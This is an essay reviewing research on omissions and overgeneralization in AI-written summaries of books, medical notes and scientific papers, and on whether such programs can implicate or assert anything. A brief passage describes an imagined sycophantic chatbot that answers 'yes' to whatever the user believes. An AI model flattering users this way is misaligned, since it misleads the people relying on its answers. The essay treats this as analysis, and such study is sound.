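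In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) paid 14 people who had read recently published novels to judge five models' summaries of whole books, 130 summaries of 26 books in all. Readers reported omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the best of the five, even though they judged about 90% of its claims faithful to the book. They reported omissions in 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries. Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of the summaries lacked key events. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries also gave too much space to the book's ending, whereas the summaries of news and reviews slightly favoured the beginning.

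### Medical notes

The largest recent count comes from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. They recruited 50 doctors and had two check each note for sentences the transcript didn't support and for clinically relevant transcript sentences the note left out. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences, and judged 3.45% of the transcript sentences to be clinically relevant but missing from the notes.

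These percentages make omissions look a little over twice as common as hallucinations, but the hallucination rate is a share of 12,999 note sentences and the omission rate is a share of 49,590 transcript sentences. The average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations, a ratio of nine to one. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, a smaller ratio because most of the omissions were minor. Notes written by people are not obviously better, since Asgari and colleagues cite estimates of at least one error and four omissions per note. Asgari and colleagues had a commercial interest in the comparison because they worked for Tortus AI, a London company, and were testing its system.

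The notes came from 18 versions of the system, and the wording of the prompt made a large difference to how much they left out. One version told the model that every decision was "life or death" and had to be 100% accurate. Its 25 notes had 24 major omissions and 114 minor ones. A later version dropped the warning and spelled out what to include, such as exact quantities, whether the patient had drug allergies, and important negative findings like the absence of fever. Major omissions fell to 10 and minor ones to 74. Another version had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, which led to 47 major omissions and 188 minor ones. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each version produced only 25 notes.

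If notes reliably record negative findings too, a note that mentions neither fever nor its absence suggests that nobody asked.

Studies of hospital summaries have also found more omissions than hallucinations, though the gap varies. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. According to Lin and colleagues, 47% of the summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. On average, the errors had a low potential for harm. In the Stanford trial, doctors gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. According to epocrates, they reported missing information in 25%, factual mistakes in 20% and invented content in 2%, and judged that 88 could do no harm.

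Lin and colleagues got a much higher figure with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had it summarize 25 hospital admissions, then gave two doctors a list of ten suspected omissions for each summary. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. This standard was generous because one doctor's agreement was enough and each suspected omission came with a machine-written explanation. The two summarizing systems also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how the doctors looked for omissions. Doctors in the Stanford trial reported problems they noticed in their work, while those in Lin's study had a list of suspected omissions to check. If that is right, feedback from users misses a large share of omissions.

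Doctors also have to leave out most of a patient's record. Lin and colleagues had a language model label the sentences in notes from 5,000 admissions, and by those labels the doctors' summaries directly stated only about 6% of them. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports that doctors rated machine-written handoff notes 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and physicians' notes 4.16. The gap in correctness was wider, at 4.52 against 4.90. These ratings give some reason to doubt that completeness is where machines do worst compared with people.

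Language technology researchers write much more about hallucinations than about omissions. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, searched the 2025 papers from two of the field's main conferences. At ACL, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At EMNLP, the counts were 64 and 1. In a collection of papers up to early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. Reiter's quick search will have missed papers that use other terms, such as "missing information" or "coverage", but these can hardly account for such a large gap. He suspects that researchers neglect omissions partly because they are harder to find. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) are among the few to work on this problem, in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*.

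### When the limits of a finding go missing

Sometimes a summary includes the main finding but omits the words that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and the other 600 were of full medical articles.

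They classed a conclusion as generalized if it did at least one of three things:

- It made a claim about a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call such sentences generics.
- It put a result in the present tense ("the treatment is effective" instead of "was effective").
- It turned a result into a recommendation.

Over half of the original abstracts already contained a generalized conclusion, but only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts did, so the change is easiest to see in those. The table shows how many summaries of those 100 abstracts had a generalized conclusion, first with a plain request and then with a request that included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

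| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking models for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalized conclusion, and raised them for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to the way people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, but they haven't tested the idea. Asking models to work "step by step" made no significant difference. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%.

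Six of the ten models generalized significantly more often than the abstracts did, and the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones. No version of Claude differed significantly from the originals, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalized conclusions where the medical abstracts had 20, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

In the one direct comparison, people generalized less than language models did. Expert-written summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly more general than the medical articles they summarized. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had almost five times the experts' odds of containing a generalized conclusion. But the experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have been less careful.

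Models may have learned to overgeneralize from scientists, who often do it too. Training on human preferences may have strengthened the habit. Peters suggests in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that raters favour answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. Language models also seem to favour broad claims more than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), the models rated scientific conclusions and generics higher than experts and laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while human respondents disliked them.

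Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. The nearest test is by Singha Roy and colleagues, who studied long research reports with citations instead of summaries of single papers. A language model scored each main claim from 1 to 5 for how far it went beyond the evidence in the cited documents, and a score of 3 or more meant the claim was materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the claims from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol scored 3 or more, compared with about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research.

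The exact percentages depend on the scoring model's judgment, but they give little reason to think newer systems have solved the problem. They also suggest that Claude's good record in the earlier experiment may not carry over to other tasks.

### A false implicature or a false statement?

Dropping a phrase such as "in this group of patients" can make a true sentence false, or leave it true but with a false implicature, depending on the rest of the sentence.

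If a summary shortens "Some patients under 60 had headaches" to "Some patients had headaches", the statement is still true, but it can mislead readers about older patients. Dropping "under 60" from "All patients under 60 recovered" can make the statement false. Leaving out the limits on a percentage can also make it false. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, gives the example of a 12% rise in the use of digital advisory tools among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region during one quarter. A summary that reports the rise without those limits counts as a hallucination in the study.

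If a summary leaves out "in the Asia-Pacific region", a person who has only the summary has no way to work out that the claim was limited to that region. In conversation, we often leave such limits unstated because listeners can work them out from the setting. At a party, for example, "Everyone has left" normally means everyone at the party, and nobody calls it false.

Generics are harder to classify. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary of one trial described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. According to the original, two specific weekly doses had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Peters and Chin-Yee note that a generic like "children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children. The trial supports the sentence about dulaglutide if it means only that the drug helps some young people for some time, in which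 case any broader claim is the reader's own inference. But if the sentence means that the drug helps young people in general for as long as they take it, the summary has stated something the trial didn't show.

The cancellation test gives some support to the weaker reading. Someone can say "Dulaglutide is effective in young people, though this comparison lasted only 26 weeks" without contradiction, which suggests that the first clause only implies a longer duration. The test isn't decisive, because people also add such phrases to clear up an ambiguity.

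The figures in the table are not rates of false implicature. Recommendations that the source didn't make are new statements, not omissions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared wording and did not check whether the broader conclusions were true. A drug that worked in one trial may well work in everyone. One of their examples of a generalized conclusion only changed "was associated" to "is associated" and kept the phrase "in adults with obesity". Few readers would find that change misleading.

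The clearest false implicatures arise when a summary reports a past-tense result but omits the context of the study, such as who took part. "The drug lowered blood pressure by 9 points" is true of the 400 adults in the trial, but a parent may take it to apply to a child.

### Skewed proportions

When a summary covers many documents, it can also give some groups or opinions more space than others. At least two standards of fairness apply: ratio fairness, where each side's share of the summary matches its share of the source, and equal fairness, where every side gets the same space. If 24 of 30 articles come from left-leaning outlets and 6 from right-leaning ones, a ten-sentence summary should be split 8 to 2 under ratio fairness and 5 to 5 under equal fairness. Implied representativeness corresponds to ratio fairness, so a summary that gives both sides equal space could mislead readers about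 how the coverage was divided.

Calling a summarizer fair means little without saying whether it meets the standard of equal fairness or ratio fairness, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. *When Bigger Isn't Better* scored open models on both, with lower scores meaning less political bias. Among the eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, Gemma 3 12B had the best score for equal fairness (0.481) and the worst for ratio fairness (0.540). The effect of size also depended on the standard. The largest Llama model did better than the smallest on ratio fairness (0.420 against 0.509) but slightly worse on equal fairness (0.613 against 0.569).

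The order of the documents can also affect whose views a summary includes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that Olabisi and Agrawal found in 2024 that when they grouped tweets by dialect, summaries could favour whichever group came first. Order hardly mattered, by contrast, for the political news articles.

It is hard to tell from one summary whether a system omits some groups' information more often than others'. One physician who tested the chart-review tool noticed that it had left out a patient's severe premenstrual disorder, even though her medication for it had changed, and wondered whether the model was biased against women's symptoms. Answering that would require comparing many men's and women's records.

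*When AI Misleads* (Kordzadeh, 2025) proposes a framework with five kinds of deception in summaries of customer reviews: omission, exaggeration, framing bias, hallucination and lack of responsiveness. It gives a measure for each. The measure for omission is how many of the reviews' topics the summary covers, and for exaggeration, how far the summary's tone departs from that of the reviews. Lack of responsiveness means that a summary hasn't kept up with new reviews. If the batteries in a model of headphones began to fail only last month, a summary from the spring could have been fair when it was written and still mislead a shopper today.

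Kordzadeh's framework defines deception as a systematic mismatch between what reviews express and what their summary communicates, so a program can deceive shoppers in this sense without anyone intending it. Kordzadeh has not yet tested the framework on real summaries.

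## What readers infer from an AI summary

Kordzadeh's measures compare a summary with its source, so anyone can calculate them without asking a reader. But whether the drug summary misleads the patient depends on what she expects of its writer, and she might expect less of a program than of a doctor.

*Speaker effects in language comprehension*, a review of research on how a speaker's identity affects understanding, notes that people often apply social norms such as politeness to computers. The review also calls for more research on how people understand language from artificial speakers. Drawing an implicature takes more than politeness, because the hearer has to consider what the speaker could have said instead.

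### Messages from ChatGPT

In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) told 40 people that ChatGPT had sent them messages about coloured shapes. On each trial, participants saw three shapes and a message, and divided 100 points among the shapes according to how likely the message was to refer to each one. They knew the sender could choose only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle".

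Suppose the screen shows a red square, a red circle and a third shape that is neither red nor a circle, and the message is "red". Literally, this fits the square and the circle equally well. But a sender who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, while there was no better message for the square. Participants who think about what the sender could have said will therefore favour the square. The patient reasons in much the same way when the summary doesn't mention kidney injuries and she takes this as a sign that there were none.

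A purely literal reader would give the square 50 points. Participants who thought ChatGPT was the sender gave it 60.4 on average. Mayn and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment from *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, in which the average was 70.8 for an adult sender and 56.8 for a four-year-old. The ChatGPT average was half as far above 50 as the adult average. The two experiments used different participants, which may explain part of the gap.

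The participants didn't seem to doubt ChatGPT's ability. After the researchers explained the reasoning, participants rated the likelihood that ChatGPT could do it at an average of 4.05 out of 5. Most of those who gave the top rating had given the square low scores. Some of them may not have seen the reasoning until it was explained, since some people stayed near 50 points even with an adult sender. But the puzzles were the same in both experiments, so their difficulty alone can't explain why people read more into an adult's messages. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may believe ChatGPT can pick the most helpful message but not expect it to.

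The patient might similarly accept the competence assumption but not count on the program to pass on what she needs to know. If the summary didn't mention a problem, that would reassure her less than if a doctor hadn't mentioned one.

According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), Rao and colleagues found in 2025 that a pun produced a smaller brain response when people thought it came from an artificial partner than when they thought it came from a human. However, a brain response to a pun is very different from a belief about side effects.

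### Alerts with something missing

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) reports an experiment in which people were much more willing to infer what a machine left unsaid. The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers that described four delivery drones, and had to click on any number that became critical. A briefing before each scene warned them about some of the coming problems, and a voice assistant gave alerts during the scene.

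For 58 participants, the assistant shortened some alerts when the briefing had given them enough information to fill in the rest. It might say "battery low" without naming the drone. For the other 56, it described problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time.

Someone going only by the words of the shortened alerts would have picked a correct number 29% of the time, but the participants' first click was correct 93% of the time. Participants took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after the end of a shortened alert than after the end of a full one. Measured from the start of the alert, they still responded about half a second sooner to the shortened alerts, because those took much less time to say.

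Das and colleagues did not include a human assistant, so their experiment can't show that people interpret a machine the same way they interpret a person. They suggest that their participants may have read so much into the alerts because of the setting, in which a fictional Mission Control gave the person and the assistant the same briefing and the two then worked as partners. Mayn and colleagues cite a similar 2023 finding by Peña and others. People took a computer partner's point of view into account less than a human's, but the difference disappeared when the researchers described the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal. If such framing matters, a hospital that introduces its program as the patient's assistant could make omissions more misleading, even if the summaries stay the same.

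Anyone who hears "battery low" in the drone experiment can tell that the drone isn't named, and the briefing helped participants work out which one it was. The drug summary gives the patient no such clue that the kidney injuries are missing.

The participants who heard only full descriptions were closer to her position, because their assistant often said nothing specific about a problem. It gave neither a briefing nor an alert for 30% of problems, compared with 3% for the assistant that shortened its alerts. The researchers never told participants how many problems they had missed. People still rated the less complete assistant helpful in 84% of scenes, compared with 93% for the other. They agreed less strongly that it had told them what they needed to know, but the two groups didn't differ reliably on whether their assistant had left out things they needed.

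A tenfold difference in omissions had only a modest effect on what users thought of the assistants. Each participant used only one assistant, so they had nothing to compare it with, but the same is true of many people who read a summary.

Participants also missed many of the problems their assistant didn't announce. Late in each scene, the assistant that gave full descriptions had run out of speaking time and could only beep, so it announced none of the 332 late problems. Its users caught 47% of them. Users of the other assistant, which announced 83% of the late problems, caught about 90%. Participants may have struggled to watch 24 numbers unaided, so this doesn't show that they took the lack of an alert to mean that all was well.

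### Summaries compared with web search

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun studied people who learned about a topic from machine-written summaries. The abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) lists seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants looked up a topic with either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote advice about it for a friend, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

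People who had used a language model wrote less informative advice, and the researchers judged their knowledge to be shallower. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that the raters found the advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

In some of the experiments, people who used a language model gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, even though both groups received identical facts. The abstract attributes the difference to the format. People searching the web have to find sources and put them together themselves, which readers of a summary don't have to do. A summary could therefore teach its readers less even if it omitted nothing.

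The reported measures also concern what people learned, but a false implicature depends on what they think the source contained. Someone with shallow knowledge may be aware that there is more to find out, but the patient could remember every word of the drug summary and still be wrong about the kidney injuries.

The format might still make omissions harder to notice. A page of search results includes links the reader hasn't opened, so she can see there is more to read, whereas a summary shows her only what the program selected. Melumad describes the appeal of language models as being able to "get a polished synthesis and move on". A patient who stops at the summary won't find out about the kidney injuries.

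### How to test the inference directly

None of these experiments asked people who had read a summary what they thought its source contained. To test this with the drug summary, researchers could ask one group, without showing them the summary, how likely the report of such a trial is to include a serious side effect. Other groups would read the two-sentence summary first, some believing that a doctor wrote it and others that a program did. The drop in the estimate from the first group to the others would measure how much the omission reassured readers, and the difference between those who believed a doctor wrote it and those who believed a program did would show how much the supposed writer mattered.

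The answers would also show how complete readers expect the summary to be. If their estimate fell from 20% to 5%, the formula for silence implies that they read the summary as if it would mention a serious side effect, when there was one, about 79% of the time. Researchers could then run the program on many trial reports that include a serious side effect and count how often the summaries mention it, to see whether readers expect too much.

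Further groups could test why readers draw the inference. Some would read a version without the sentence about headaches, which should reassure them less if they reason from a threshold of importance. Others would be told that the program had received only half of the report. If people apply the competence assumption to programs too, this group should infer less from an omission. Zhang, Bergen and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives*, describe earlier work by Goodman and Stuhlmüller that tested the same idea with human speakers. When someone says that some of today's letters have cheques inside, people are less likely to infer "not all" if they know the speaker has checked only two of the three letters.

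How the summary reaches the reader might also matter. *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures* (Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous, 2025) reports that people drew more implicatures overall when the experiment included a cooperative and knowledgeable conversation partner. Researchers could compare the same two sentences in an unsigned document and in a chat window where the program has a name and answers the patient directly.

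The hardest part of testing what readers infer from an omission would be asking about it without pointing it out. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) includes a test item in which someone asks Betsy how their friend Alex's performance went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." Participants choose what she meant from four options, and the expected answer is that the performance was dull. Betsy was asked for an opinion, so anyone can see that she hasn't given one. A patient reading a summary of a drug report may not have asked anything, and a researcher who asks her about serious side effects may draw her attention to a gap she would otherwise have missed. The researcher could first ask whether she would take the drug, and only then what she thinks the report said.

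### When another program reads the summary

Language models also read summaries. A hospital might use one model to summarize the trial report and another to answer patients' questions from the summary. If a patient asks whether the drug is safe, the answer will depend partly on what the second model infers from the summary not mentioning kidney injuries.

Ginige Batlle and Rohde (2026), in *Expectations in implicatures*, compared 35 people with ChatGPT 5.2 on short dialogues in which the preceding question made an unsaid alternative more or less obvious. In one, Manu says of Toby's house, "It's small." If Jeanne has just asked, "Toby's house is tiny, right?", his answer suggests that the house isn't tiny, because he could have agreed. The suggestion is much weaker if she has only asked whether he has been there. Other dialogues used roundabout wording, as when Ethan says it looks as if someone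 went to John's head "with electric-powered cutting implements". This suggests a bad haircut, especially if Sofia has asked whether the haircut is any good.

The preceding question affected how both people and ChatGPT interpreted the dialogues. In people, the effect was similar for both kinds of dialogue. In ChatGPT, it was smaller for words like "small" than for roundabout wording. Ginige Batlle and Rohde conclude that the model relies more than people do on surface cues in the wording, and less on what a cooperative speaker could have said.

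If the same holds for summaries, a model might take "Some patients had headaches" to mean "not all" regardless of what the summary was for. But when a summary leaves out a topic, there is no word like "some" to prompt the inference. A reader can infer something from the omission of serious side effects only if they expected the summary to mention them, and ChatGPT seemed to differ from people in this kind of expectation. The dialogues didn't include missing topics, so we can't tell from them whether a model would infer more or less than the patient does.

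The four-step argument also requires readers to consider what a writer would have said if things had been different. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore to test whether 12 language models interpret sentences this way. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it.

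The models generally judged such sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. They accepted the sentences far more often if the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. Their judgments therefore seemed to reflect that the problem lies in asserting the sentence.

Zheng and colleagues then tested each model as a speaker and as a listener. As a speaker, the model rated how likely a character called Robin was to say various things in 12 situations. In one kind of situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but doesn't believe it. For example, she has seen inspection results showing that a glass walkway is safe but still thinks it's unsafe. Most models treated "It isn't safe" as something she could say and ruled out "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." This fits a norm that speakers should assert only what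 they believe.

As the listener, the model read the odd sentence and rated how likely Robin was to be in each situation. Many models accepted situations in which they had ruled the sentence out as speakers. Across the four model families, the average rate of this mismatch ranged from 27% to 58% with step-by-step reasoning and from 2% to 34% without it. A few models were consistent in every situation.

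The models' written reasoning suggests that they often recalled a rule about Moore's paradox. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many models were better at judging whether wording was appropriate than at producing appropriate wording. This is compatible with the mismatch Zheng and colleagues found, because a model can interpret wording accurately without working out what a speaker would have said. It might reach the patient's conclusion from a learned rule such as "summaries of drug trials mention serious side effects". The conclusion would then be only as reliable as the rule, which the drug summary doesn't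 follow.

A careful reader would also consider who wrote the summary. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), people and models followed instructions, some of them incomplete, from two partners called Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. GPT adapted to the two partners much as people did. Gemini's mistrust of one partner carried over strongly to the next, which was unusual in people, and Claude showed no sensitivity to which partner gave the instructions. If a model is equally insensitive to who wrote a summary, it will draw the same conclusion about the kidneys whether the summary came from a program that nearly always reports serious side effects or one that often misses them.

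## Whether a system without communicative intentions can imply anything

The patient inferred from the drug summary that nobody in the trial suffered anything worse than a headache. It doesn't follow that anything implied this. Someone who sees dark windows may conclude, wrongly, that nobody is at home, though the windows haven't implicated anything. A short argument based on Grice's theory puts the patient in the same position:

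1. To implicate something is to mean it.
2. To mean something, one must have a communicative intention.
3. Summarizing programs have no communicative intentions.
4. Therefore, summarizing programs implicate nothing.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The summary would still have caused the patient's false belief, but it would not have implicated anything, so there would be no false implicature. Some philosophers reply that programs do have something like communicative intentions, and others reply that meaning something requires less than Grice thought.

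### How chatbots work and how they converse

In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly describes a tension between how developers build chatbots and how well chatbots converse. He thinks we can explain how a chatbot predicts its next words without mentioning intentions, beliefs or knowledge, and that its design gives us no more reason to attribute these to a chatbot than to an equation. Yet chatbots answer questions, ask for clarification and challenge details. Connolly cites a 2023 study by Cai and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched people on ten of twelve psycholinguistic tasks, including drawing inferences from sentences.

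Theories that explain conversation by speakers' beliefs and intentions have trouble with chatbots. Connolly uses implicature as his example. In June 2023, he set up a version of Anthropic's Claude to ask him what he thought of the film *The Tree of Life*. He answered that he was delighted when the credits started rolling, and Claude responded as if he had said he disliked the film.

Between two people, this would be a plain case of implicature. But Connolly argues that the speaker implicated nothing under Grice's conditions, which require the chatbot to presume that the speaker was observing the maxims and to suppose that he disliked the film. Connolly takes presuming and supposing to be kinds of belief, so if chatbots have no beliefs, people can't implicate anything to them either.

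Suppose the patient had asked for her summary by typing, "My father's blood-pressure tablets damaged his kidneys. What did this trial find?" A doctor would realize that she wanted to know about kidneys. If Connolly is right, the patient didn't implicate this to the program, so leaving the kidney injuries out of the summary doesn't disregard anything she implicated.

That is hard to accept, and Grice's conditions don't commit us to it if they concern only what a hearer may or must suppose, whether or not any hearer does. If the teacher's reference letter had been lost in the post, he would presumably still have implicated that his student was no good at philosophy. Likewise, the patient could have implicated her concern as long as she thought the program could work it out. Someone who shared Connolly's view of chatbots wouldn't think so, and couldn't intend to give a program a belief she thought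 it couldn't have.

This solution relies on the patient having thoughts of her own, so it doesn't help when the program is the writer. To show that the drug summary carried an implicature, we would have to find a communicative intention in the program or show that something else can take its place.

### Internal states that work like intentions

One reply is that an intention is any state that steers behaviour towards an outcome in the right way, and that a program can have one. Connolly mentions a simulated town built by Park and colleagues, in which characters driven by language models shared news, arranged to meet and organized events. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent whose words reflect what it believes and wants, according to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić,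 2026).

There is some evidence that language models have internal states resembling intentions. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) cites an experiment by Todd and colleagues, who found patterns of internal activity that correspond to tasks such as translating into Spanish or finding a word's opposite. The researchers could start or interrupt a task by changing its pattern. These "function vectors" resemble intentions because they seem to guide what a model does rather than record how things are.

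Perhaps a similar pattern makes a program summarize. But one can intend to summarize the trial report without intending to make the patient think that nobody was seriously ill. A clerk who copies out two lines of the report, for example, intends to summarize it but may not have thought about patients. To support an implicature about side effects, the program's state would have to concern what the reader will believe about them.

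Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have states of this kind. Developers train chatbots to produce text that scores highly with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers human raters would prefer. Nothing guarantees that a reward model will consistently favour texts that convey a particular message. They imagine a sycophantic chatbot whose user asks whether claim P or claim Q is right and adds that he thinks it's P. The chatbot answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It consistently favours the word "yes", whatever the sentence conveys. A summarizing program might similarly tend to end on a mild note, and the patient's belief about serious side effects would be a by-product.

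Stone and Stojnić also draw on theories on which forming an intention means making a commitment. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train stops considering later ones, even if one would have suited her better. They think it unclear whether a chatbot, which developers have optimized to produce high-scoring text, commits itself to any outcome in this way.

The argument from training isn't decisive. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but people intend many things that have nothing to do with reproduction. Training on raters' preferences might likewise have produced internal states that represent what readers will believe, if such states helped the model get higher ratings. Only evidence about the models themselves could show whether it did.

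### Objectives instead of intentions

Another reply accepts that programs have no communicative intentions but denies that they need them. Connolly describes Green and Michel's proposal in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022) that a machine can perform some speech acts if it has objectives. They take the idea from the philosopher David Armstrong, who pointed out that someone who intends to do something believes she can do it, but she can have an objective without believing she can achieve it. Green and Michel add that some intentions seem to involve consciousness, and that having an objective doesn't suggest this.

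A summarizing program may well have the objective of producing a short, accurate summary. Omitting the kidney injuries might serve that objective by saving space, and the patient's false belief would be a side effect. If the program's objective were to reassure her, its output would vary in ways that kept her reassured. Given 500 words instead of two sentences, it would still leave out the kidney injuries and anything that hinted at them, such as advice to have regular kidney tests. If the longer summary did mention the injuries, reassurance probably wasn't the objective.

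Even a program that aimed to reassure the patient might not implicate anything. Connolly notes that Green and Michel's notion of an objective isn't reflexive. Unlike a communicative intention, such an objective doesn't include the aim that the audience recognize it. The program would therefore be like the employee with the croaky voice, who manipulates his boss without implicating anything.

### What it takes to assert something

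Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker must meet two requirements to be capable of assertion. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, which Williams and Bayne explain as the function of being true or informative. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

According to Butlin and Viebahn, language models that have only learned to predict text lack the descriptive function that assertion requires. Models later fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may have it, but they still can't assert anything, because nobody can sanction them.

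This may seem wrong, since users often complain about chatbots and stop trusting them. Williams and Bayne explain that sanctioning, as Butlin and Viebahn understand it, has three conditions:

- Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn grant that users can track a chatbot's reliability and that training on human feedback may make it sensitive to their judgments, but they deny that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report wrong readings. The complaints change what the thermometer does but don't harm its interests, because it has none. They suggest that a chatbot would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests.

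If that is right, having an objective isn't enough for assertion. The thermometer arguably has the objective of giving accurate readings, but it asserts nothing.

A program that met both requirements still wouldn't necessarily implicate anything, because an implicature depends on what a speaker is trying to convey to a particular audience, not only on a general ability to assert. For example, a doctor can assert "Some patients had headaches" to a colleague who has read the trial report without implicating anything about more serious side effects.

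The requirements also apply better to sentences than to omissions. A program fine-tuned for groundedness meets its requirement if the source supports every sentence, so the drug summary would pass. Developers could instead train a program to mention every serious side effect. If it then left out the kidney injuries, the omission would be a malfunction rather than an implicature, like a smoke alarm failing to go off in a fire.

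Sanctions also work less well for omissions. The patient can't penalize the program for leaving out the kidney injuries unless she finds out about them, and the raters whose judgments shape its training may not find out either. Users can track a program's credibility more easily when it makes false statements. Even people are harder to hold to what they implicate than to what they say. A doctor who had written the two sentences could protest that she never said there were no other side effects.

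### Partial speakers

Williams and Bayne call chatbots "proto-asserters", a category between full speakers and systems that assert nothing. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "Zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. It's hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she only partly grasps what words mean, what other people think and what the norms of assertion require.

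Chatbots also have some of the relevant abilities and lack others. They can defend a claim or retract it, and can switch between apparently stating facts, asking questions and making up stories. But Williams and Bayne describe chatbots' ability to reason about other people's mental states as "at best brittle", based on evidence up to 2024. Green and Michel don't think speech acts can be partial in this way, and hold that a speaker either promises or doesn't.

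Suppose Williams and Bayne are right, and suppose the toddler was also sick on the bus. When her father hears "Zoo!", he learns where she went. He doesn't conclude that the journey was pleasant, because he doesn't expect her to mention everything that matters. Despite her partial abilities, he can learn from what she says, but he can't infer much from what she leaves out. The same may be true of the drug summary, where proto-assertion gives us more reason to treat the sentence about headaches as something the system said than to treat the unstated message as something it implied.

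Choosing what to leave out also depends more heavily on understanding the audience, since an omission that misleads the patient won't mislead the cardiologist who has read the report. Williams and Bayne suggest that proto-assertion may require only some sensitivity to what an audience knows and needs, which language models may have. We could test for this sensitivity by telling a program who its reader is. If it left out the kidney injuries for the cardiologist but included them for the patient, we would have some reason to credit it with a partial ability to implicate. If it gave both readers the same two sentences, the patient could infer no more about bad news from what it left out than the toddler's father could infer about the bus from her silence.

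### Pretending that someone wrote it

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Fintan Mallory compares talking to a chatbot with playing a game of make-believe. As Connolly describes the view, a chatbot's outputs have no meaning of their own, but users respond to them as if a person had produced them. The users know they are doing this, so they aren't deluded, just as children who treat a cardboard box as a fire engine don't believe it could put out a fire.

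The game can easily include implicatures. The patient pretends that a competent, helpful writer has read the trial report and summarized it for her. Within the pretence, the writer would have mentioned any serious side effects, so the omission implicates that there were none. This explains why the message seems clear to her, even if the program did not intend to convey it.

But the patient really believes that the drug has no serious side effects, and she may really take it, whereas a child who smells smoke doesn't rely on the cardboard box. Mallory's account therefore needs to explain which conclusions people may carry over from the pretence into real life. For the patient, that depends on how often the program mentions serious side effects. The account also requires her to know that she is pretending. If the hospital gives her the summary without telling her that a program wrote it, she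 is not pretending but mistaken about who wrote it.

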